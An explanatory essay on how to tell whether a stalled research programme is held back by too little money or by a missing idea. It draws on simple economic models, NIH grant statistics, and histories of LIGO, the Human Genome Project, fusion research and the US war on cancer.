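# Telling whether a stalled research programme is limited by money or by missing ideas

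## What it means for money, or ideas, to limit research

Governments, foundations and private donors fund research to reach particular goals, such as a vaccine, a better battery or a mathematical proof. Some research programmes spend money for years and get hardly any closer to their goals, and people who study science disagree about why. Some think these programmes have too little money. Others think they lack an idea, and that spending does little until somebody has it. Still others think there is enough money but it comes in the wrong form, for instance as many small grants when the work needs one large team. A funder who wants to speed up a stalled programme has to work out which explanation applies, because the remedies differ.

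Suppose a foundation is choosing between two research programmes. One aims to develop a vaccine against a parasitic disease. Its researchers agree on ten candidates but have had enough money to put only two through trials. The other aims to find a battery material that stores far more energy than present ones. Its laboratories have made and tested nearly every compound that current theory recommends, and none has worked. Both publish plenty of papers, but neither has come noticeably closer to its goal in ten years.

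A research programme is a line of work by many people toward one goal, with shared methods and assumptions. It has stalled when it has made little progress toward that goal for years, however many papers its members produce. Its binding constraint is the input that would raise progress most if increased now, while increasing the others would do little. The vaccine programme seems to be limited by money, and the battery programme by a missing idea, which is a concept, method or result without which no amount of work along known routes reaches the goal. The binding constraint can change. If a chemist found a promising new family of compounds tomorrow, the battery programme would soon be short of money to test them.

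### Average and marginal returns

Either programme could show the foundation a good record. The battery laboratories might cite the patents and cheaper batteries produced per million dollars since 1990, which is an average return on all the money spent. The foundation's choice depends on the marginal return, the progress that additional money would bring, and this can be far lower. The early money may have paid for the easy discoveries, or for developing one good idea that the field has since used up.

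Economists describe the link between inputs and output with a production function. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, use this one for academic research:

Y = A · B^g · R^(1−g)

Y is the quantity of knowledge a researcher produces, B is the research budget and R is the time spent on research. A is productivity, or how much the researcher produces from given inputs. The exponent g lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of money relative to time. It is also the elasticity of output with respect to funding, which is the percentage change in output from a one per cent change in funding when nothing else changes. Because the two exponents add up to one, doubling both money and time doubles output, but doubling money alone less than doubles it.

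The average return in this function is Y/B. Differentiating Y with respect to B gives the marginal return, g · Y/B, or g times the average. If g is 0.3, the next dollar yields 30% of what the average dollar has yielded.

In a simplified field where output varies as funding to the power 0.3 and everything else stays fixed, doubling the budget raises output by 23%, because 2^0.3 is about 1.23. If the first $100 million a year bought 100 units of progress, the second $100 million buys 23. A sudden rise in funding can also push up wages and equipment prices, a concern raised about the doubling of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) budget. If costs rise by 20%, the doubled budget buys only 1.67 times as much as before, and output rises by 17%.

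The 0.3 is only an example, and g differs between fields. Bertolotti and colleagues used a survey in which about 4,000 professors at large US research institutions said how much salary they would give up for guaranteed research money (for example, an extra $250,000 or $1 million over five years) or for freedom from administrative duties. They inferred each professor's g from the answers. About a fifth of the professors have values below 0.2 or above 0.6. Doubling the budget raises output by 15% when g is 0.2 and by 52% when it is 0.6. The averages are highest in chemistry and engineering, where laboratories need costly equipment, and lowest in the social sciences. These estimates depend on hypothetical offers and on what professors believe about their own work, so they are better evidence that the elasticity varies than of its exact size in any field.

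Assuming that research time is fixed also understates the effect of money. These professors spend about 4.5 hours a week raising funds and 18.5 on research, and guaranteed money lets them move some of their fundraising hours to research. When Bertolotti and colleagues simulated a large rise in guaranteed funding, leaving out this shift made the estimated effect roughly half its size.

The function has a more serious limit when applied to a stalled programme. Y includes knowledge of every kind, even papers that bring nobody closer to the vaccine or the battery. Y also always rises with B, so in the function more money always helps at least a little. A missing idea can only appear as a low value of A, but so can poor equipment or weak staff, and the function gives a funder no way to tell them apart.

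### Ripeness and execution

A simple model, offered purely as an illustration, puts the missing idea in directly. Let p stand for ripeness, which is how likely routes already known would be to reach the goal if researchers fully carried them out. Let e be the chance that those routes do get carried out. Then:

chance of success = p × e

The chance that work on known routes gets done is e = 1 − exp(−kF), where F is the money spent on those routes and k measures how readily spending turns into finished work. With no spending, e is zero. As F grows, e rises quickly at first and then flattens toward 1, since there are only so many known routes to pay for. Doubling F squares the chance that the work stays undone. If e is 0.2, doubling F lowers that chance from 0.8 to 0.64 and raises e to 0.36.

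The table applies this to the vaccine and battery programmes, and to a young field that has neither much money nor a good plan.

| Programme | p | e | Chance of success now | If F doubles | If p rises by 0.05 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 0.80 | 0.20 | 16% | 28.8% | 17% |
| Battery | 0.05 | 0.90 | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9% |
| Young field | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1% | 1.8% | 2% |

Doubling the spending adds nearly 13 percentage points to the vaccine programme's chance of success, but less than half a point to the battery programme's. An insight that raised p from 5% to 10% would help the battery programme ten times as much as doubling its budget. If k is the same in both programmes, doubling the battery budget also costs about ten times as much as doubling the vaccine budget, because it takes about ten times as much spending to reach an e of 0.9 as to reach 0.2. One more dollar raises the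 chance of success by p · k · (1 − e), which is 0.64k for the vaccine and 0.005k for the battery, so the foundation's next dollar would add 128 times as much to the chance of success if spent on the vaccine.

That comparison assumes that the dollar pays for more work on known routes, but money can also raise p. A grant might let a chemist spend three years on an unfashionable theory, or bring in physicists who have never worked on batteries. Suppose the battery programme moved half of its existing budget to such exploration. Its e would drop from 0.9 to 0.68, and if the exploration produced nothing, its chance of success would drop from 4.5% to 3.4%. But the exploration would only have to raise p from 5% to 6.6% to make up the loss. The same move would lower the vaccine programme's chance of success. Halving F there cuts e to about 0.11, so even if exploration made it certain that some known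 route would work, the chance of success would fall from 16% to 11%. Whether more money would help a programme therefore depends partly on what the money is spent on.

Nobody can observe the model's p or e, and the two are not fully separate, since people working on an old route sometimes find a new one by accident. The model also doesn't estimate how much exploration it takes to raise p, which is a large part of what the rival views of stalled research disagree about.

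### Growth diagnostics

Development economists have a method for finding binding constraints in a whole economy. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) noted that several countries had carried out many of the standard recommended reforms in the 1990s and still grew slowly. They advised governments to stop working through long lists of reforms and to look for the constraint with the highest shadow price, which is the gain from easing it slightly. In the p × e model, the shadow price of money is p · k · (1 − e).

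In the late 1990s, Brazil's economy was short of money and El Salvador's was short of ideas. Interest rates helped to reveal the difference, even though both countries saved and invested little, had workers with few years of schooling, and so seemed to need more savings and more schools. In 1998 Brazil's overnight interest rate, after inflation, was above 30%, and the country was already deep in debt to foreign lenders. Hausmann and colleagues wrote that it had "more ideas than investible funds". El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, and its banks had so much spare cash that they were lending to firms in neighbouring countries. When Salvadorans abroad sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment did not change. Cotton had gone, coffee was in crisis, and entrepreneurs had found few new lines of business to replace them.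 The three economists use "ideas" to mean profitable things to produce, not scientific ideas, but the same distinction applies to research.

Schooling followed the same pattern. Brazil and El Salvador both had little of it, but an extra year raised earnings a great deal in Brazil and by less than the regional average in El Salvador. So having little of something is not enough to show a shortage, and a research field with a tiny budget may already have all the money it can use.

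Getting the diagnosis wrong can do harm beyond wasting money. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, gives the example of foreign finance flowing into a country that lacks things worth investing in, which raises the currency and hurts exporters. Similarly, a surge of grants to a research field with nothing new to try could bid up salaries there and pull good people out of fields with plenty of ideas to test.

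Later work reduced the search to four signs. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US foreign aid agency, has countries look for them before it agrees on what to fund. MCC's *Guidelines for the Constraints to Economic Growth Analysis* says a constraint is likely to bind if its shadow price is high, if easing it changes the outcome, if people are trying to get around it, and if those who need the least of what is scarce do best. Each sign can be translated into research terms, though some of its meaning is lost.

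Research money has no interest rate, but researchers give things up to get it. The survey that Bertolotti and colleagues used measures this almost directly: the median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for another dollar of research funds, and $68 for one hour less of administration. But these figures measure what an input is worth to the professor, and a professor in a stalled field still needs grants to publish and win promotion. Eager applicants are therefore weak evidence that money limits progress toward the goal. A lack of them is stronger evidence that money is not the limit. If funders cannot find proposals they want to support, or if grantees use the money to work on neighbouring topics, the field looks like El Salvador. If ideas are scarce, universities should also compete hard for the few people with a fresh approach, and any new method that works should spread through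 the field very fast.

It is hard to test whether money speeds up progress, because funders tend to favour fields that already look promising, and that promise may explain any progress that follows. A funding shock, meaning a change in research money that was not caused by how promising the research looked, helps separate the two effects. If money is the limit, progress toward the goal should pick up some years after such an increase in funding, and a rise in the number of papers would not be enough to show this. If ideas are the limit, progress should jump when a concept or instrument arrives from another field, even if the budget stays flat.

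Researchers respond to the two shortages in different ways. Those without money share instruments, borrow computer time, run experiments with spare funds from grants meant for other work, or accept company funding with conditions attached. Those without ideas screen thousands of compounds because no theory narrows the search. They may also recruit from other disciplines or hold workshops on the foundations of their subject. The two shortages are not always easy to tell apart. Screening without a theory is expensive, so the laboratories doing it will sincerely tell a funder that they need more money.

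An example of Hausmann's, which Hahn quotes in *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, illustrates the fourth sign. Camels thrive in the Sahara and hippopotamuses are scarce there, which suggests that water limits animal life. In a field short of money, the camels are theorists and people who reanalyse old data, while the hippopotamuses are teams that need a clinical trial or a particle beam. In a field short of ideas, projects that need no new concept do best, such as bigger datasets and finer measurements of familiar quantities. But cheap, safe projects also flourish wherever hiring committees count papers, so their success may have another cause. Rodrik took the camels as a warning against asking successful firms what holds them back. The same warning applies to surveys of grant-holders, which miss the people whom the constraint drove out. Hahn was less worried, thinking that successful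 firms would probably still mention the constraint.

An analyst has to combine these signs, since any of them can mislead. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, describes the logic as Bayesian: the analyst starts with a probability that a constraint binds and revises it according to how often the observed symptom goes with that constraint. A stall is one such symptom, and the more fully researchers have pursued the known routes, the more strongly it suggests that ideas are missing. Suppose a funder at first gives the known routes a 50% chance of working, and the programme then fails. If there was a 90% chance that researchers had fully carried out those routes, the probability that the routes work falls to about 9%. If that chance was only 20%, the probability falls only to 44%.

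Lippolis also collects objections to the method. Philippe Aghion and Steven Durlauf point out that it cannot handle cases where both supply and demand are lacking, which is the young field's position in the table. Francisco Rodriguez asks why a government should remove one constraint entirely when it could halve two. The p × e model gives his objection some support. Doubling the young field's spending while raising p to 0.10 increases its chance of success from 1% to 3.6%, a larger gain than the sum of the gains from making each change alone. MCC reports that countries most often name three binding constraints. Avinash Dixit wanted analysts to have a table of causes and symptoms, with probabilities. Economists could try to build one from dozens of countries with comparable statistics. A funder looking at one stalled programme has only a few loosely similar fields for comparison, and will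 usually have to rely on a rougher judgement.

Rodrik concedes that nobody can be sure of having found the right constraint. He defends the method by arguing that anyone who recommends a remedy must say which constraint they think binds and what evidence they have. A programme officer who wanted to double the battery budget would have to name the untested compounds the money would pay for.

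## The case that money is the limit

People who think that money limits research, in biomedicine or in younger fields such as AI alignment, often start with the good proposals that nobody funds. In biomedicine, scientists send the NIH tens of thousands of detailed proposals every year, describing what they would do with more money. Panels of experts rank them, and the NIH funds some of the best and turns down the rest.

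### Scores, cut-offs and success rates

At least three reviewers read each application and score it from 1 (best) to 9, according to the NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). Their panel normally discusses the better-scoring half of its applications. Every panel member scores those, and the NIH averages the scores. Because some panels score more harshly than others, the NIH also calculates a percentile for most applications for R01s, its standard research grants. An application at the 5th percentile ranks above 95% of those the same panel reviewed, according to *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators*.

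About half of the NIH's institutes used to set a payline, a percentile cutoff within which they funded nearly every application. NIH (2025) told them that, from January 2026, they should stop relying on paylines and weigh scores alongside health priorities, geography and career stage. Scores still matter, but applicants can no longer tell from their score alone whether they will be funded.

The success rate is the number of applications funded in a year divided by the number reviewed. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) gives these figures for research project grants:

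| Fiscal year | Applications | New or renewed awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 51,883 | 11,052 | 21.3% |
| 2024 | 55,418 | 10,265 | 18.5% |
| 2025 | 62,592 | 8,161 | 13.0% |

Success rates differ widely between fields. In 2024 they were 13.4% at the National Cancer Institute and 31.5% at the institute for general medical sciences, according to ACT for NIH's *FY2024 Success Rates for the Eight Largest NIH Institutes* (2025). The cancer institute funded every application ranked in the top 10% that year. By July 2025 it expected to fund only the top 4%, according to ASTRO's *NCI to limit grant awards, Senate moves on health* (2025). DrugMonkey (2026), in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, puts the cutoff for the NIH as a whole at the 4th percentile too, down from about the 9th. DrugMonkey, an anonymous biomedical scientist who sat on a recent review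 panel, remembers very good proposals with enthusiastic reviews that are not among the funded grants, and expects a similarly low success rate for 2026.

This drop happened even though the NIH spent 3% more on research project grants in 2025 than in 2024. It paid for more of them in full at the start instead of year by year, which left less money for new awards. Applications also rose by 13%. With only as many applications as in 2023, the same 8,161 awards would have meant a success rate of 15.7%. The number of new and renewed NIH grants of all kinds recovered in 2026 to within 2% of the 2024 figure, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), but applications kept growing. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for a single review round that year and more than 35,000 for a later one.

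Extra money can itself attract applicants. The success rate for NIH grant applications fell from over 30% to about 20% within a couple of years after the doubling of the agency's budget ended in 2003, as applications surged (Berg 2026, *Understanding and Modeling NIH Research Grant Success Rates*). Berg finds that the rate closely follows the inflation-adjusted budget divided by the number of applications. A low success rate therefore shows that money is scarce relative to applications, but not necessarily relative to good ideas.

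### How good the rejected proposals are

A low success rate would do little harm if reviewers were turning down weak proposals. Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied some 130,000 funded NIH grants and found that a reviewers' score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-up patents (recounted in Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025, *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*).

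But today's funding cut-offs fall among the very best scores, where the score barely predicts a grant's productivity. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants in the same data that scored at the 20th percentile or better. Grants in the top two percentiles earned more citations, but beyond those the percentile was almost useless as a guide. When one grant was taken from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Fang and colleagues concluded that the NIH was leaving considerable productivity "on the table".

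All these grants had won funding, so the lower-ranked ones may have been better than the average rejected proposal with the same score. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* covered 39,337 applications, of which the NIH funded 17.4%. It found that as scores worsened, the NIH funded fewer applications, and the funded projects differed more from the applications that reviewers had scored. Programme staff may have picked out the most promising low scorers or had applicants improve their plans.

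Even so, proposals at the 8th percentile are unlikely to be much worse than those at the 4th. This is consistent with the low marginal returns in Bertolotti and colleagues' production function, which describes the effect of giving one researcher a bigger budget. Here the extra money would fund a different laboratory's proposal, and the return could be close to the average. However, that return is measured in citations, and a stalled programme can still receive many citations.

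### If the NIH had been 40% smaller

Drugs are a better measure than citations of what the public wants from biomedical research. In 2025, when the Trump administration was proposing to cut the NIH's budget by about 40%, the economists Pierre Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat examined the effects of a hypothetical earlier cut of that size in "What if NIH funding had been 40% smaller?", published in *Science*. They used the priority order in which the NIH funded grants from 1980 to 2007, and labelled the bottom 40% "at-risk" because a smaller agency would probably have dropped those first. They then searched the patents on 557 drugs that US regulators approved between 2000 and 2023 for links to that research. MIT's *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* (2025) describes the results.

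Forty of the drugs, or 7%, had a patent that directly acknowledged NIH support, and 14 of those had a link to an at-risk grant. Many more had an indirect link, with 59.4% having a patent that cited at least one publication partly funded by the NIH and 51.4% having one that cited at-risk research. One of these was Gleevec, which turned a deadly leukaemia into a manageable disease. Its developer, Brian Druker, told Fierce Biotech (*'Alternative history' of the NIH*, 2025) that the work would have been impossible without earlier NIH-funded research, including the discovery of the abnormal protein that the drug blocks, so public money had helped to produce the idea for Gleevec as well as to carry it out.

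A citation does not show that a drug depended on the research, as the four economists acknowledge. Patents cite papers for many reasons, and a patent that cites several is likely to include one from an at-risk grant by chance. If 40% of NIH-funded papers came from at-risk grants, a drug whose patents cited four of them at random would have an 87% chance of citing at least one. So the 51.4% shows how widely companies draw on this research, but is weak evidence of how many drugs would be missing without it.

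The economists therefore also counted drugs for which at least a quarter of the patent citations went to at-risk research, and found 65, or 11.7%. Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025) takes this as the share of drugs that seem to depend substantially on grants a smaller NIH would not have made. That is more believable than half, but the threshold is arbitrary, because a drug can depend completely on one cited paper in a hundred or cite thirty it didn't need.

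These counts could also understate the true effect. They leave out vaccines, gene therapies and other biological drugs, grants made after 2007, and discoveries that led to a drug only through later research. They also leave out scientists who would never have got started. But other funders might have supported some of the lost projects. Azoulay told Fierce Biotech that people should take the analysis "seriously, even if they don't take it literally".

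The 14 directly linked drugs, 35% of the 40 drugs with any direct link, may be the most useful result for deciding whether money or ideas are the limit. If low-ranked grants had been nearly worthless, that share should have been far below 40%. Fourteen is a small number, but the result fits the finding that reviewers can hardly tell good proposals apart. Studies designed to isolate cause and effect also find a benefit from more money. For example, *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) estimates that another $10 million of NIH funding leads to 2.3 more private patents.

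### LIGO and the Human Genome Project

NIH-wide results are averages over thousands of lines of research, most of which have not stalled. Advocates of more money also point to individual programmes whose researchers knew what to build long before anyone paid for it.

The clearest example of a research programme limited by money is LIGO, the US observatory that first detected gravitational waves. Einstein had predicted these tiny ripples in space in 1916. In 1972 Rainer Weiss, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a detector that would send laser light down two long arms at right angles and compare the returning beams, since a passing wave would stretch one arm and squeeze the other. He also calculated how much ground vibration, heat and flickering laser light would disturb the measurement. By the end of the 1970s astronomers had watched two orbiting stars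 draw together at the rate expected if they were losing energy to gravitational waves, so there was little doubt that the waves existed.

Teams at MIT and Caltech tested the method on small prototypes and in 1983 gave the US National Science Foundation (NSF) a study of a detector several kilometres long. The NSF's board approved construction in 1990, 18 years after Weiss's report. By 1994 the budget was $395 million, the largest for any project in the agency's history. The first detectors ran from 2002 to 2010 and found nothing. After an upgrade that cost the NSF another $205 million, LIGO recorded two merging black holes in September 2015. By then the NSF had spent about $1.1 billion over four decades.

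In 1991 this looked much less certain. Tony Tyson, a physicist who had searched for gravitational waves, told Congress that a full-size observatory was premature because the prototypes were far less sensitive than it would need to be. LIGO's leaders knew that the first detectors might see nothing, so they planned buildings and vacuum tubes that could house better ones. Some of the necessary techniques came out of the cheaper work. In the early 1980s Ronald Drever, who led the Caltech group, proposed a way of reusing the laser light, and British and German physicists later tested quieter glass-fibre mirror suspensions on a smaller detector. In the p × e model, modest grants for prototypes raised p, and the construction money then raised e.

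In 2005, LIGO's detectors reached the sensitivity target the team had published. A funder could see that the machine worked as designed and that a better one had a good chance of success, even though LIGO's eight years without a detection might have looked like a stall.

The Human Genome Project also began with a workable method. In 1977 Frederick Sanger published a way to read the order of the chemical letters in DNA, and Leroy Hood's laboratory at Caltech automated it in 1986. In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years to map and read all 3 billion letters of human DNA. The project started in 1990, finished in 2003, two years early, and cost $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars.

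When the Human Genome Project began, reading each letter of DNA cost a few dollars. At $3 a letter, one pass through the genome would have cost $9 billion, three times the planned budget. The planning committee therefore wanted the early money to go into maps and cheaper sequencing. Engineers cut the cost by more than nine-tenths, which took a great deal of invention but no new principle, since they kept Sanger's basic chemistry.

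About 8% of the human genome remained unread in 2003, mostly long repetitive stretches that the machines could not piece together. Another team filled in nearly all of it in 2022 with newer instruments that read much longer pieces of DNA. More money for the 2003 machines would have done little to fill in that part, which needed a better method.

Both projects are famous because they worked, and hindsight makes it easy to say that only money was missing. A fair test would also include programmes that looked just as ready but failed despite being funded, and programmes that never got the money, though nobody can now check whether those were ready.

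### Fusion

Nuclear fusion research may be limited by money. Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, as the sun does, and the main approach uses magnets to hold a plasma, a gas of charged particles, at over 100 million degrees. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan that estimated when a demonstration power plant would be running under different budgets. The estimate was 1990 with the largest budget, and 1993, 1998 and 2005 with three smaller ones. If funding stayed flat, practical fusion power might never arrive.

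In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a fusion demonstration plant by 2000, at an expected cost of about $20 billion over 20 years, but most of the money never came. Annual spending on magnetic fusion peaked at under $500 million in the mid-1980s, and Congress cut it by a third in 1996, to about $240 million. After inflation, this was below even the plan's flat budget. In 1986 the government closed a $372 million fusion machine in California as soon as engineers finished it, before it ran any experiments. Many fusion researchers conclude that the plan was never tried and that the lack of money explains the result.

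But no budget could have produced a working plant by 1990 with the physics known in 1976, and the plan was made before anyone knew how hard the physics would be. In the early 1980s, experimenters found that plasmas in the leading design, a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak, lost heat faster as heating increased. Designers had hoped the main US tokamak would produce as much fusion power as it took to heat the plasma, but in 1994 it produced little more than a quarter of that. A European tokamak reached about two-thirds in 1997.

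Supporters of more funding can reply that physicists learned all this from machines that somebody had to pay for. In 1982 a German team unexpectedly found a way of running a tokamak that made it hold heat about twice as well, and later designs rely on it. More machines would have meant more chances to find it sooner. This is a good argument for funding experiments, but anyone who makes it gives up the plan's claim that a given budget would buy a power plant by a given date.

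One important advance, stronger magnets, depended on a discovery made outside fusion research. At a given ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure, fusion power per unit of volume rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives 16 times the power. In 1986 physicists at IBM in Zurich discovered a new class of superconductors, and related materials later made much stronger magnets possible. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a US company, and MIT tested a large magnet of this kind in 2021. A bigger fusion budget in 1976 would probably not have led to the discovery of these superconductors, but it might have let researchers find the heat-loss problem several years earlier, while the power plant planned for 1990 was still only a design.

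## The case that ideas are the limit

The superconductors that fusion needed came from physicists who were not working on fusion. People who think missing ideas hold research back see this as the usual pattern. They argue that some goals depend on an idea nobody has had yet, and that funders cannot commission it because nobody can specify it in a contract or predict who will find it. Money aimed at the goal therefore pays for more work on known approaches, which produces papers and trials but little progress. Critics have made this argument about Alzheimer's research, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI alignment, has made it about its own field. The best-known test of the argument is the "war on cancer" that the United States began in 1971.

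### Fields that are not ready

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wanted a better way for governments to choose between fields of science. In "Criteria for Scientific Choice" (1963), which appears in the National Institutes of Health's *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator*, he proposed asking whether a field is ready for exploitation, whether its scientists are competent, and what it would do for technology, neighbouring sciences and society. He thought a field's value to outsiders mattered more, but readiness is the relevant criterion for a stalled programme.

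Weinberg then graded several fields. He thought the behavioural sciences had able people and important problems, but doubted that the researchers saw how to attack those problems. He thought their tiny budgets were right for fields without "deeply fruitful, and generally accepted, points of departure". He gave top marks to molecular biology, which was producing a stunning result almost every month. He wrote that money was not limiting its growth, so the government should pay to train more researchers. His example of a mistake was fusion, where the United States had started a large programme in 1952 in the belief that success was much closer than it was.

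In an essay two years later, Weinberg described a field as ready when a lack of large-scale support is the main thing holding it back. This is the same as being limited by money, so a funder still has to find out which fields are ready. Weinberg thought only experts in a field could judge this, though he complained that panels of such experts were judge, jury, plaintiff and defendant at once. His own judgements were mixed. He rated nuclear energy, his own field, as very ripe, and expected that a tenth of the effort going into manned spaceflight could produce, within 15 years, reactors able to use a nearly unlimited supply of uranium and thorium. Such reactors still supply almost none of the world's electricity, partly because ordinary uranium stayed cheap. He was less sure about manned spaceflight, because nobody knew how well people would stand radiation and long weightlessness, but astronauts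 landed on the Moon six years later.

The biologist Peter Medawar thought good scientists judge for themselves which problems can be solved. "Good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve," he wrote in a book review reprinted in *The Art of the Soluble* (Medawar, 1967; quoted in Taylor, 1991, *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*). He thought this was why some of the most important problems in biology were not yet on anyone's agenda. If Medawar was right, a funder who offers money for a problem that good scientists avoid will attract weaker scientists, or good ones who relabel their existing work.

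Many scientists thought cancer was too complex to approach and doubted the competence of those who worked on it directly, according to *Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977), a history of the 1971 cancer law. But scientists can also avoid a problem because it is unfashionable or because nobody funds it. Rettig compares them to the drunkard who looks for his keys under the street lamp because the light is better there. In such cases, money for the neglected problem might be well spent.

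In *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977), the economist Richard Nelson asked why a country that could land people on the Moon had made so little headway in its poorest city districts. In *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (2011), he contrasted the many diseases people have learned to prevent or cure with the education of children, where he saw little progress. He gave two reasons for such differences in his slides for *The Uneven Evolution of Human Know-how*. Some fields get more and better resources, and some problems are harder, in part because the underlying science is weaker.

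Weak science makes it harder for people to improve what they do. Nelson argues in *Bounded Rationality, Cognitive Maps, and Trial and Error Learning* that a theory that gets the causes roughly right is less likely to fail when circumstances change. An antibiotic that cures an infection in one hospital will usually cure it in the next, so doctors can build on each other's results. A reading scheme that works in one school may fail in another, and teachers often cannot tell which part of it mattered. More money for reading schemes would then produce more trials but little accumulated knowledge. Nelson's comparison of schooling with the Moon landing is imperfect, though, because people disagree about what schools are for, while everyone agrees on what counts as reaching the Moon.

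### What the cancer campaign promised

In December 1970 a panel of doctors, scientists and business people told the US Senate that the country could conquer cancer if it spent enough and organised the work properly. Mary Lasker, a philanthropist, had done more than anyone to get the panel set up. Senator Ralph Yarborough pointed out that the government was spending 89 cents per American on cancer research, less in total than Americans spent on ballpoint pens. The panel wanted to raise the National Cancer Institute's budget from $230 million to $400 million in one year, and to between $800 million and $1 billion by 1976. It also asked for a national plan and a new agency, independent of the NIH, to conquer cancer "at the earliest possible time".

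According to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*, President Nixon called in January 1971 for the kind of effort against cancer that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. It describes the aim of the resulting law as nothing short of eradicating cancer. Nixon signed the law that December, after Congress had decided to leave the cancer institute inside the NIH.

Lasker's allies believed they had taken the need for ideas into account. The panel said that discoveries of the past decade had opened far more promising areas than ever before. Sidney Farber, a children's cancer specialist who worked with Lasker, had argued since the early 1950s that laboratory results were far ahead of their use in patients. He had reason to think so, because doctors had improved survival by trying treatments and keeping those that worked. By the early 1970s, drugs had raised median survival for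 children with acute leukaemia from four months to three years in many clinics, though nobody knew what caused the disease. Across all cancers, the share of patients who lived five years after treatment rose from less than one in five in 1930 to about one in three by the late 1950s.

The NIH and most biomedical scientists opposed the panel's plan. Many of them believed that the main obstacle was ignorance of how healthy and diseased cells work. Rettig traces this view to a committee that advised the government on medical research in 1945 and wrote that "Discovery cannot be achieved by directive." During the war, the committee had seen new malaria drugs come from a coordinated attack on the disease and penicillin come from fundamental research. The opponents also had a personal stake, since the plan threatened their control over how the NIH spent its money.

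Sol Spiegelman, who ran Columbia University's cancer research institute, compared an all-out effort against cancer with trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. In *Moonshot Science*, the microbiologists Casadevall and Fang (2016) conclude more generally that big projects succeed when the basic science is already there and engineering remains. When the United States set out to build an atomic bomb, physicists had understood nuclear fission since the late 1930s, and the Moon landings relied on seventeenth-century physics and on German missiles of the 1940s. The rule is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Weinberg knew Newton's laws in 1963 but was still unsure about sending people into space.

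### What nobody knew about cancer genes

In 1971 nobody had identified a human gene whose mutation causes cancer. That year Alfred Knudson, a geneticist in Texas, studied children with retinoblastoma, a cancer of the eye. Some had affected relatives and tumours in both eyes, while others had one tumour and no family history. Knudson proposed that the cancer requires two mutations, and that children in the first group inherit one of them. The American Association for Cancer Research's history of the field lists this "two-hit" hypothesis under 1971. Researchers isolated the gene 15 years later.

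Biologists could not have found the gene in 1971 on any budget, because they had no method for finding it. They had only just discovered restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at specific places and later made it possible to copy and map genes. That discovery came from research on how bacteria defend themselves against viruses, which few planners would have included in a programme to cure cancer. Practical methods for reading DNA arrived only in 1977.

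The cancer institute's planners spent much of their directed money on available ideas. One programme screened chemicals for drugs that killed tumours. Another looked for viruses that cause human cancers, since scientists already knew of viruses that cause tumours in chickens and mice. Officials chose the lines of research and paid for them through contracts instead of the NIH's usual grants. By 1977 the federal government was spending four times as much on cancer research as before the law.

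The virus programme failed to find viral causes for most of the leukaemias and common tumours it was meant to explain, because most of them have other causes. Viruses do cause some human cancers, including most cervical cancers. The age-adjusted US death rate from cancer kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, largely because fewer people smoke. *What Are the Reasons for Continuing Failures in Cancer Therapy?* discusses a *Nature* editorial which noted that cancer was still the country's second leading cause of death 50 years after the law.

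Drug screening went better. In the 1970s doctors found that a drug combination including cisplatin cured most men with advanced testicular cancer, which had usually been fatal. The idea came from a biophysicist studying bacteria in electric fields, who noticed that something from his platinum electrodes stopped the bacteria dividing. The cancer institute had the laboratories and hospitals to test it. "Conquering cancer" covered about a hundred diseases, and known methods could work against only some of them.

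### How the money bought ideas anyway

The failed virus search is also the best evidence against the view that money cannot buy ideas. One of the viruses under study causes tumours in chickens through a single gene. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues in San Francisco, partly funded by the cancer institute, found nearly the same gene in healthy chickens. The virus had picked it up from a bird's cells. So the genes that cause cancer could be the body's own, damaged or switched on at the wrong time. In 1982 several laboratories showed that a gene from a human bladder tumour differed from the healthy version by one letter of DNA. The critics of 1971 had said this kind of idea was missing, and researchers reached it with viruses, techniques and people that cancer money had helped to support.

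Treatments followed, including the leukaemia drug Gleevec, which blocks a protein whose gene researchers first found in a virus that gives mice leukaemia. The benefits spread to other diseases too. Doctors reported the first AIDS cases in 1981, and scientists identified the virus within two years because they already knew how to grow and study retroviruses, the family it belongs to. The first drug against it, approved in 1987, was a compound a chemist had made in 1964 to treat cancer. Casadevall and Fang credit earlier cancer spending for the speed of this work.

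Defenders of the war on cancer can therefore accept that nobody could produce the missing idea on demand and still deny that the money was wasted. A funder who pays many good people to study cells, viruses and genes does not know which of them will find something, but raises the chance that somebody will. In the p × e model, such spending raises p. Spiegelman was looking for viruses in human tumours with the cancer institute's support, so he evidently did not think researchers should wait for a Newton.

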